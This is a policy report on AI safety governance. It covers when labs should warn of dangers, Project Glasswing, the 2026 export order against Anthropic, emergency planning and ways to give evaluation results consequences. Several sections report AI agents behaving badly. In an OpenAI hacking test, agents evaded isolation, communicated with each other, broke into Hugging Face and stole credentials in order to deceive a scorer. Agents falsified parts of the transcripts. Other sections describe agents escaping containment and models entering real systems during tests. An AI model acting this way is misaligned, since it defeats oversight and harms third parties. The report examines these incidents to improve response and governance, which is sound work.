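Doubling the benefit doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each one makes the rival speed up, so accelerations become four times as frequent. Someone who studied only the published warnings would see twice as many, from laboratories no more advanced than before, and might wrongly conclude that a new reward for reporting had worked perfectly. The paper recommends comparing public warnings with confidential test records held by an overseer. A legal duty to publish every finding would not solve the problem here, because the rival's estimate would rise to 60% and the rival would always speed up.

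### Whether the warning is still worth giving

A warning can reduce the risk of an accident even if it sometimes makes a rival speed up. The paper proves that voluntary warnings reduce this risk overall when the laboratory's only reward for warning is a lower risk of an accident that would also hurt it. Such a laboratory spends resources preparing the warning and may lose its lead, so it would warn only if it expected the defenders' precautions to reduce the risk by more than a faster rival would increase it.

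That reasoning fails once the laboratory gains something else from warning, such as a subsidy or good publicity. Suppose a warning leads defenders to cut the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, while a rival that speeds up adds 4. When the laboratory's benefit from warning, b, is 2.8, the rival speeds up half the time, so the average warning lowers the risk by 1 point. At b = 5.6, the rival always speeds up, so a warning raises the risk by 1 point. The total risk is lowest at b = 2.1, so an outside reward is useful only if the laboratory's own benefit is below 2.1, and only to make up the difference.

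A confidential channel can help more than a larger reward. Suppose a laboratory can still warn publicly for a benefit of 2.8, or tell defenders privately for a benefit of 2.4 because the report reaches fewer of them. An advanced laboratory loses 4 if a public warning makes the rival speed up. Reporting privately avoids that risk but gives up 0.4, so the laboratory is indifferent between the two channels when the chance of a speed-up is 10%. In the model, the chance settles at that level, down from 50%. Advanced laboratories now report 24% of the time, with about half of those reports made privately, and less advanced ones report 26% of the time, always publicly.

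These results assume that private reports never leak and that a public warning reveals nothing except the danger. The model has only one sender and one rival, each of which decides once. It assumes that the rival would keep to its planned pace if it heard nothing. The sender's lead must be small enough for the rival to catch up, since an insurmountable lead might discourage the rival. The guarantee about voluntary warnings assumes that one accident would hurt both companies. It can fail if a warning protects the sender's customers while a faster rival endangers people the sender does not care about.

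### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic warned that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it.

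Anthropic did not put the model on general sale. Through Project Glasswing it gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

Each audience learned something different. The public got the announcement and technical details of some flaws that already had patches. Defenders got full reports on their own software, and US officials discussed the model's abilities with Anthropic. Rivals could read the model's benchmark scores, and one of them, Google, could use it as a launch partner.

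OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing", according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. Altman runs a competitor, but his criticism still matters because, if Anthropic benefited from the publicity, its decision to warn does not by itself show that the warning made people safer. The danger could still be real. Anthropic reports that the UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish.

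It is unclear whether the announcement made any rival speed up. A week later OpenAI expanded its own programme giving security professionals access to its models, but that programme had existed since February, and helping defenders is not the kind of acceleration the paper warns about. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* notes that the public record cannot show whether OpenAI changed its release schedule. It does report that OpenAI began work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Anthropic published benchmark scores with its warning, so rivals could see its progress directly.

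### Whether defenders can keep up

Software companies usually publish a flaw 90 days after someone discovers it, or about 45 days after a fix is available if that comes first. The delay gives users time to update. Anthropic follows this convention, and its public count shows how far fixes have lagged behind reports. Openwall (2026) recorded the May figures, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

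| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be repaired | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Not known to be repaired | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws with a known repair doubled, but the backlog tripled. Some reports in the backlog may not describe real flaws, because 3,225 of the November reports went to maintainers without an outside check. The count of repairs may also overstate the programme's success, because it includes repairs that maintainers have released but users may not have installed.

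According to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design repairs. Many of them are volunteers. Companies working on their own code moved much faster, using a publicly available Claude model to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. An advisory body that plans to send warnings should therefore find out how many its recipients can handle, and perhaps pay for extra help. Publishing flaws on a fixed deadline is risky when most still have no repair.

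In a short post, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move". He complained that maintainers had fixed almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic expected people to trust it without seeing the details.

Anthropic has a partial answer to the second complaint. For each finding, it publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the full report. Nobody can reconstruct the report from the code, but changing even one word of the report would produce a different code. When Anthropic later publishes the report, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that Anthropic has not altered the text. *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how to do this. By November, the list of hashes had 7,349 entries.

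Readers cannot judge from a hash whether a flaw is real or serious; they have to wait for the report. The dates in Anthropic's list also come from its own records and can be earlier than the day it first published the hash. Still, an evaluation institute could, at almost no cost, publish the hash of a confidential test report on the day it finished, so that neither the institute nor the developer could change the findings unnoticed before release.

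Anthropic chose the Glasswing partners itself, and so decided which companies could strengthen their defences first. It has suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and governments might be better suited to such work. In October 2026 it moved to three levels of access, which qualifying security professionals can apply for. That is fairer than a private list of partners, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

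### Shared scientific assessments

Two advisory bodies now review published research on AI to give governments a common understanding of its risks, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for global warming. Neither body tests models or handles secret findings.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Countries at the 2023 AI summit in Bletchley, England | UN General Assembly resolution 79/325 |
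| Task | Summarise the evidence on general-purpose AI's abilities, risks and safeguards | Assess AI's opportunities, risks and effects for all member states |
| Members | More than 100 contributing experts, plus advisers nominated by 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD | 40 experts from every region, serving in a personal capacity |
| Leadership | Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist | Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist |
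| Latest full report | 3 February 2026 | Preliminary report, 1 July 2026 |

Britain commissioned the safety report, and its AI Security Institute provides the staff who support it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) states that the experts had full discretion over the content. The February edition found that AI was still improving rapidly, especially in mathematics, coding and working without supervision, and advised developers to combine several kinds of safeguard. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* adds that the report describes new abilities as unpredictable and states that companies' economic incentives hinder transparency.

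The UN panel covers a wider range of subjects, including education, human rights, culture and child safety. Its main warning is that governments need evidence to act, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that there was growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI, and that science could not guarantee that more capable systems would not cause catastrophic harm. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told governments not to wait.

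Neither body can see what companies keep private. *International AI Institutions* reports a concern that restricted data would make research on digital technology much harder than research on the climate. It also notes that the climate panel followed almost two decades of international assessments, whereas scientists still disagree about some of the risks of AI. The two AI bodies draw on much of the same research and share a leader, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between fully independent groups.

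Reports can also fall behind events. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained that one report a year was not enough and introduced shorter updates. The February report still came out five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the UN panel published its report at the start of the month of the break-in. In September, Bengio told the UN Security Council about agents that had escaped containment and launched coordinated cyberattacks. A speech can respond to events faster than a report by 40 or 100 people, but it carries only the speaker's authority.

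Particular government decisions are hard to trace to either report. The safety report was prepared in time for a summit in India in February, and the UN panel presented its findings to governments in Geneva in July. Ressa asked in an interview with UN News (2026) whether member states would now act. The next UN dialogue is not until May 2027, according to Fudan University.

Findings about particular models have had more visible effects than general reports. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the US government asked OpenAI to limit an early version of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while the government assessed the model's abilities. The government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict two models because of their cyber abilities. A general report gives officials less to act on because it doesn't name a model to restrict or a flaw to repair.

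The safety report's influence is also difficult to measure because, according to Inside Privacy, it makes no specific policy recommendations, which helps it remain neutral. The National Transportation Safety Board, by contrast, can calculate how often people follow its advice because it addresses each recommendation to someone and records the response. A scientific panel could remain neutral and still ask each government to state, within six months, what it had decided to do about the main findings and why.

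## Preparing for emergencies

A government can take six months to answer a scientific report, but it may have only hours to stop an AI system that is attacking a hospital's network. That is too little time to work out who should decide, whom to call and whether the developer can switch the system off.

Few governments seem to have settled these questions beforehand. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information. It found the most progress in setting up institutions, and significant gaps in incident reporting, coordinated emergency response and cross-border exercises. Some countries may keep their emergency plans secret, so the assessment could understate how ready they are.

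### What to arrange in advance

An advisory body can contribute to every part of readiness, but most parts also depend on either a willing company or a legal power.

| What to arrange | What an advisory body can supply | What needs legal authority |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed definition of an incident | A severity scale with worked examples | Making every company use it |
| Reporting line | A contact who answers day and night | A duty to report by a deadline |
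| People on call | Its own experts, and a contact list for each developer | Summoning a company's staff if they refuse to help |
| Access to logs | A standard for what to record and how long to keep it | Making a company preserve logs and hand them over |
| A way to limit or withdraw a model | Advice on graded controls, and tests of whether they work | Ordering a company to use them |
| Exercises | Scenarios, referees and a list of lessons | Making companies and agencies take part |
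| A decision on who may order what | A guide to existing powers and their gaps | The powers themselves |

The definition of an incident determines what people report. It should cover near misses and incidents involving models that a company uses only internally. A simple scale might have three levels: an agent that gets around a control but stays inside the developer's network, one that enters somebody else's systems, and one that disrupts an essential service. The deadlines for telling the evaluation institute could be a week, a day and an hour, respectively.

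Planners also have to choose which emergencies to prepare for. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) observes that current policies are built around a fairly small number of specific threats, although AI's abilities can emerge abruptly and its failures are hard to predict. Incident databases sort failures by cause and harm, not by remedy. Planners may do better to start from what responders must be able to do. For example, a company's ability to cut a model off from the internet within ten minutes helps whether a criminal has hijacked the model or the model has exceeded its instructions.

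Some remedies work only for models on a company's own servers, so a plan for an open-weight model has to rely on warnings, software repairs and help for victims.

### Sharing response plans

Companies' safety frameworks cover prevention in detail but include little on how developers, governments and infrastructure operators would work together if it failed. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, calls this the coordination gap. Even very reliable prevention fails eventually. If safeguards have a 99% chance of stopping each serious incident, the chance that at least one of 100 independent incidents gets through is 63%.

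Mengesha expects companies to spend too little on preparing, because each bears the full cost of its own preparations while everyone shares the benefit. Uncertainty makes this worse. Mengesha cites experiments on climate change in which players stopped contributing enough to avert a disaster when they did not know exactly where the danger point was. They wanted to cooperate, but each expected the others to hold back.

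Other fields have tools for preparing for emergencies. Nuclear agencies share a standard scale for classifying incidents, so they do not have to argue about terms during a crisis. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain signs of disease within a set time. Each US infrastructure sector has a lead agency that brings operators together.

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry for AI. A public authority would keep a library of possible emergencies, chosen by an independent panel. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. It could publish the scenarios but restrict access to the plans.

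Suppose an unidentified AI model carries out an automated attack on a bank. Three developers might each plan to search their own logs once the bank sends them evidence, while the bank plans to send evidence only to the police. Each plan looks reasonable alone, but a reviewer could discover in an afternoon that together they leave the developers waiting for evidence they would never receive.

A minimum version needs only a set of scenarios, willing participants, a reviewing body and regular tabletop exercises, in which people talk through a simulated crisis. An advisory body could start this version now. Mengesha's full version also rewards good plans with government contracts, public computing resources or lighter regulation. Companies might also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act as promised. An advisory body cannot offer most of these incentives itself.

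Mengesha acknowledges that organisations might file impressive plans they cannot or will not carry out, which might make everyone feel safer than they should. Unannounced exercises would be a good check. For example, an institute could call a developer's emergency contact on a Sunday and time how long it takes to reach someone who can stop a model.

### A larger CAISI

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes expanding CAISI into CAISI+, with 80 to 150 technical staff. CAISI+ would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run, at least four times CAISI's budget for 2026.

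The director of CAISI+ would by law be the president's principal adviser on AI risks. In an emergency, the director could put an assessment into the president's daily intelligence briefing, issue a "Critical AI Threat Warning" and convene senior officials of the National Security Council. This would give CAISI+ much better access to decision-makers than a testing centre inside a standards agency has, but the director still could not order a company to do anything.

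CAISI+ would also need a highly secure computing facility, because some tests require a copy of a model's weights, which a foreign government might try to steal. The Federation expects full capacity to take more than 18 months, so a government that started only after a disaster would not have the facility in time to respond to it.

In the meantime, the Federation suggests using CAISI's voluntary agreements to arrange emergency access to models. It also wants the White House to examine whether Congress should add powers to require incident reports, issue subpoenas, test models or oversee computing. Until Congress adds such powers, a president who receives an urgent warning has to rely on laws written for other purposes.

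### The June order against Anthropic

On Friday, 12 June 2026, the Trump administration restricted two models that Anthropic had recently released, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. A Commerce Department letter, which Anthropic received at 5:21 p.m., barred any foreign national from using either model without a licence, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

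According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. Commerce relied on its power to set interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

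Both uses were new. Commerce had not previously treated an AI model itself as a controlled item, and it had said in three published opinions that remote access to cloud software was not an export. A bill to extend its authority to remote access was still before Congress. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood the concern to involve a jailbreak, and said officials had given it only verbal evidence. The company said it had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique revealed a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*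 reports the administration's account that Amazon had raised concerns about jailbreaking and Anthropic had not responded seriously.

Both accounts could be accurate, since a company may dismiss a report because it thinks the flaw is minor. But they leave it unclear how much warning Anthropic had. Anthropic had spent weeks before the launch testing Fable's safeguards with the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers, but this cooperation did not protect it from a sudden order.

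Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export control bureau, later told a House committee that the order followed an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said the assessment was CAISI's job, according to S&P Global (2026). By his account, CAISI provided the technical judgement, and another part of the same department had the power to act on it.

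On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, which he reserved the right to change "at any time". He found that appropriate safeguards were now in place, but Axios reported that it was unclear how Anthropic had addressed the concerns. Fable 5 remained unavailable until 30 June, when Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing the export bureau's evaluation of the risks they "now presented" (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic had restored Fable 5 worldwide by the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

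### Whether a statutory process would have been fairer

*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Representative Liccardo's office, lists twelve questions that four members of the House sent Lutnick on 18 June. The members asked whether other public models had the same ability, whether Commerce had tested them against the same standard, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem, what would end the restriction and who would decide. A company facing such an order should have answers to most of these questions within days.

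The lack of a law written for AI emergencies probably made the order more arbitrary. Export law restricts foreign access, so Lutnick imposed a rule about nationality, even though an American can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreigner can. The order was prompted by a worry about one technique but ended up cutting off every customer. Is-informed letters are also private, and Kessler said this one did not need the review by other departments that a licence application gets. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* argues that Commerce may have no option except one-off private orders unless the government considers broader safety rules.

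However, Commerce could have published its reasons without a new law. The House members also asked whether it had followed the consultation and public notice procedure that export law already sets for emerging technologies. If Commerce bypassed that procedure, it might bypass a new one too. A process with full hearings could also be too slow if a model really were helping people attack a power grid.

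A law could address the problem of speed by letting the government act first and justify itself soon afterwards. An emergency order might take effect immediately, but officials would have to show the company their evidence within 48 hours and get an independent technical review within a week. The order could expire after 14 days unless a court extended it. The restrictions on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so under this rule the government would have had to defend them in court at least once. If CAISI had supplied the original assessment, somebody else would need to do the review.

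Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair statutory process. Kessler seems comfortable with the present arrangement. He told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary route in Trump's June executive order. That may lead more companies to participate, but it may also bring the loss of openness that the Atlantic Council warned about.

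The episode also showed that Anthropic had only a crude way to comply. If a developer could disable one ability, or limit a model to verified customers, officials would have options other than doing nothing or shutting the model down. An advisory body could help developers build and test such controls without needing any new authority.

### The July breach of Hugging Face

An order limiting customers' access would not have prevented the next emergency, because the model mainly responsible was not available to customers. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards turned off to show their full abilities. The models worked as agents that were supposed to have no contact with each other or the open internet. They got around both restrictions, broke into part of Hugging Face's systems, and obtained credentials and some internal data.

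OpenAI published a detailed timeline in August. The table combines it with Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | Event | What people knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchange messages and reach the internet during training | An internal OpenAI team sees some of this |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detects suspicious activity | On-call staff trace it to a hacking test and advise that the test can continue |
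| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal software service | Leaders responsible for incidents do not realise how much the agents are communicating |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume after repairs | OpenAI believes it has fixed the weakness |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI is unaware |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach, which it has also reported to law enforcement | It knows an AI system was responsible, but not whose |
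| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face | It asks as a customer whether its own data is safe |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests | OpenAI sees no link to Hugging Face yet |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds stolen Hugging Face credentials and contacts the company | Both companies realise they are investigating the same attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role | The public learns who was responsible |

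OpenAI had monitoring tools and people on call, but no clear rule about which behaviour should stop a test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI says the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents. A definition that covered any unauthorised contact between agents would have caught the behaviour in May.

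Delays in the response also mattered. On Sunday 19 July, the alert came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents inside OpenAI's network read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool. The weekend may have slowed the response. OpenAI had shut down the model family's known workloads by 23 July but found another copy running on 29 July. A company cannot quickly withdraw an internal model if it does not know everywhere the model is running.

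The clearest gap outside OpenAI was the lack of a reporting line between the victim and the developers. Hugging Face said publicly on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had attacked it. If an evaluation institute had then asked every frontier developer to search its records for connections to Hugging Face, OpenAI might have found the answer up to three days sooner. This would have needed a contact list, some goodwill, and someone at each company who treated the request as urgent, but no legal power.

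Hugging Face had another difficulty that a plan could have prevented. When it tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers, and examined more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Developers could verify likely victims and give them suitable access in advance, whereas OpenAI did so for Hugging Face only after the breach.

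OpenAI is now writing much of what was missing from its emergency planning. It says it will define severity levels and the response each requires, name the teams that must take part, and decide who may pause a test, isolate a system or approve a restart. Its summary also covers notifying affected parties but does not mention a government contact. An outside body could ask for the finished plan and test it.

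### METR's investigation

OpenAI invited the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research to study how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found and the terms they worked under. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two because OpenAI invited them back twice, partly to fill gaps they had found in the data. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

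Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had communicated and about 700 had joined the attack. They concluded that the agents could already produce the answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could deceive it. OpenAI (2026) had said in its first public statement that the models were trying to get the solutions to the test, and its report, published on the same day as Wijk and colleagues' findings, still describes an attempt to find the solutions. The difference matters because hiding the answers more carefully would do little to stop agents that are trying to fool the scorer.

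OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which excluded earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own network, and the company's response and planned repairs. The researchers could therefore explain much of what the agents did but not why staff had let the test continue in June. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model, so the researchers could read its transcripts but not run new experiments on it. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI has also not published the specific instructions it gave the agents.

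AI agents had falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts that the researchers evaluated, although only on a small scale. There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. An emergency plan should therefore provide for a copy of the logs that the systems under investigation cannot alter, and enough people to check the AI's analysis.

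OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of its scope and terms. The researchers say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The researchers admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and say this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right to the evidence would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

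METR had proposed a more regular system on 28 July, while the incident was still under investigation. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious cases in depth, ideally with independent researchers. Investigators would examine what motivated the agents and how training produced those motives. They would also need good security. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys earlier in the year and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

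### Other companies' disclosures

Soon after OpenAI's report, Anthropic disclosed four similar cases between 30 July and 9 September, in which Claude models had entered real outside systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had ignored signs that the systems were real, but it found no attempt at concealment in these cases. UK government testers reported a separate incident.

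It is hard to tell from these disclosures which company has the bigger problem, because a developer that searches its records thoroughly and publishes everything will look worse than one that does neither. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. A letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) quotes an OpenAI employee who told Time that related incidents had "been happening for a while" internally. With a common definition and a confidential register, an evaluation institute could at least compare how often each company finds such incidents and how long it takes to report them.

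### What followed in law

After the Hugging Face breach, officials who can demand evidence got involved. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and other states asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios. Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator, asked on 9 September whether OpenAI had restricted the information available to METR and Redwood. Josh Hawley, a Republican, sent 16 questions as a Senate subcommittee prepared its own investigation, according to IAPP. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

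Lawsuits can force a company to produce documents, but they are slow and encourage its staff to say as little as possible. They also aim to establish blame, whereas an emergency body mainly needs to learn how to prevent another incident. Two experts, Arnold and Llerena, argue in a Common Dreams article that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate an AI incident. They propose a federal body, similar to the National Transportation Safety Board, that could compel documents and testimony, examine the AI systems and bring in groups such as METR.

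Members of Congress have also proposed powers to intervene. Representative Lieu's office describes two bills: a Kill Switch Act that would let federal authorities halt AI models, and a bipartisan House bill that would require independent security audits by Commerce Department-accredited auditors. A power to halt models would fill the largest gap in the readiness list, but without rules on evidence, review and expiry, it could be as arbitrary as the June order. It would also have to cover models in training and internal testing, since OpenAI never intended to release the model that led the attack on Hugging Face.

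## Giving test results consequences without a regulator

Until Congress creates a power to halt models, a bad test result hurts a developer only if somebody else acts on it. In the two-laboratory example, an evaluator that caught a quarter of breaches removed the temptation to be Fast only if each caught breach led to a fine of at least 8. A cancelled contract or a lawsuit that cost the laboratory 8 would have the same effect. An evaluator can trigger such a loss by reporting its findings to people who would act on them, so its designers need to know whether buyers, insurers, courts or rivals would impose a loss that large.

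### Buyers

A government can refuse to buy any model that a recognised evaluator has not tested. Developers can still decline the test, but they lose the sale. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that US federal agencies keep untested frontier AI off their own systems and devices. In sensitive settings, agencies would also stop buying products that rely on untested models, so a software company with federal customers would have a reason to ask its AI supplier to have the model tested.

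This rule rewards a company for taking the test, even if its model does badly. To give the result consequences, agencies would also need to set a pass mark. Even then, the penalty may be too small. Suppose that skipping some tests lets a company release a model three months early and earn an extra $1 billion, while its federal contracts bring in a profit of $200 million a year. It could lose those contracts for four years and still be better off. The threat of losing contracts is therefore more likely to persuade a company to accept a test than to delay a release. The five companies that have sent models to CAISI may have done so to win federal sales, but they may equally have wanted goodwill, expert testing or fewer rules, so their cooperation is weak evidence that federal purchasing influences companies.

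Private customers often discourage safety work by leaving a company when that work delays its releases. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, adds that the company may then lose the investors who pay for its next model. Customers do punish faults that hurt them, which was probably one reason OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. But a bank has no commercial reason to avoid a model that might help a stranger make a weapon.

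The law could give test results consequences. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes a national register of frontier models that Hadfield proposed in 2023 with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly. Developers would tell the government, in confidence, how large a model is, what data they trained it on, which tests they ran and what risks they know of, but they would not have to pass any test. Commercial buyers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, much as employers do for failing to check that a worker may legally work in the country. If one developer disclosed a dangerous ability, the government could suspend a model's registration, and the model's customers would have to stop using it. The scheme would also cover foreign developers, since they would need registration to sell in the country. Hadfield leaves open how it would apply to a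 business that downloads an open-weight model and runs it internally.

### Insurers and courts

An insurer can base a developer's premium on test results. Suppose a policy pays up to $500 million and the insurer estimates a 1% chance each year of paying the full amount, for an expected cost of $5 million. If an audit raises that estimate to 3%, the expected cost rises to $15 million and the premium rises by about $10 million. This increase is small compared with an extra $1 billion from an early release. The insurer has more influence if it can refuse to renew the policy until the developer fixes a fault, but the developer can then go without insurance unless a law, an investor or a customer requires it.

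A larger policy might be hard to find. Thomas notes that the pool of private nuclear insurers offers only $500 million of cover, less than the $750 million to $2 billion for a single commercial aircraft, and that the US government provides a further layer above it. A private insurer would not pay for losses above its limit, so a catastrophe that cost far more than the limit would have little effect on its premium.

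Insurance against hacking provides some evidence that insurers can change their customers' conduct. According to Thomas, insurers failed for decades to make their customers safer, because the data they needed was secret, hard to interpret and soon out of date. In the past several years they have succeeded, mostly by insisting on long-established practices such as prompt software updates and a second proof of identity at login. This suggests that an insurer could get a careless AI developer to adopt precautions that its rivals already take. It is weaker evidence that insurers could reduce dangers for which nobody has yet worked out the right precaution.

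Courts can make a developer pay damages to people harmed by its model. An evaluator's report strengthens such a case if it shows that the company knew of a danger and released the model anyway. Some companies would respond by fixing the fault, while others might avoid commissioning tests whose results could be used against them in court. An evaluator that needs developers' consent to test their models could then lose access.

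Liability is also limited, since a company cannot pay more than it has. If a company worth $500 billion takes a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing $10 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $10 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $500 million. It therefore has a financial reason to care about at most 5% of that harm. Thomas discusses one remedy, punitive damages for near misses, which a company could afford. Legislators or judges would first have to define a near miss, and he expects AI to change faster than their definitions.

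In its blueprint, OpenAI says liability law should preserve accountability for severe harms, with no blanket protection for developers. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique that borrows the blueprint's title, Khan (2026) objects that this is a position but not yet a legal standard. Liability usually depends on whether someone behaved carelessly, but the blueprint refers only to the severity of the harm. It also does not specify who could sue, or whether following the rules would protect a company from lawsuits or only give it a better defence.

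It is too early to tell whether lawsuits have made frontier developers more careful. OpenAI was already rewriting its safety framework in August 2026, three months before California sued it over the Hugging Face break-in. The prospect of a lawsuit may still have contributed to the rewrite.

### Coordinated pausing

Rival developers can give test results consequences themselves by agreeing to stop together. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) sets out a five-step scheme for doing this.

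1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and pauses work on similar models. It also restricts access to similar models already in use and holds back related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer isolates the model that failed, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards, preferably with an outsider overseeing the work.
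5. Developers resume once they reach a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the threshold that triggered the pause.

The third step distinguishes the scheme from a company's own safety framework, because a developer's rivals stop too. In the two-laboratory example, a developer that stops alone gets the lowest payoff. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that in September OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from its isolated training environment. OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". No agreement obliged its rivals to stop, or even to check whether their own models could escape in the same way.

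Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who holds developers to it.

| | Voluntary pausing | Pausing agreement | Mutual auditor | Legal requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How rivals learn of a failure | Published results | The developer tells them | The shared auditor tells them | The regulator tells them |
| Who checks that they pause | The public and whistleblowers | The other developers | The auditor | The regulator |
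| Cost of breaking the pause | Bad publicity | A penalty set by contract | Damages for breach of contract | Fines |
| Who decides when work resumes | Each developer | The developers together | The auditor | The regulator |

Contracts require developers to pause in the second and third versions, and a law does so in the fourth. Alaga and Schuett prefer any of these to purely voluntary pausing, in which a developer can choose tests that its model will pass. They think the mutual auditor comes closest to being both useful and achievable, but that the law should eventually require pauses. Because a company can break a contract and pay the penalty, they suggest tying the penalty to revenue so that this isn't worthwhile even for a very profitable model. Cloud companies could also write pauses into their terms of service and cut off computing power to a developer that ignored one. That would work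 poorly for developers that own their data centres, such as Google.

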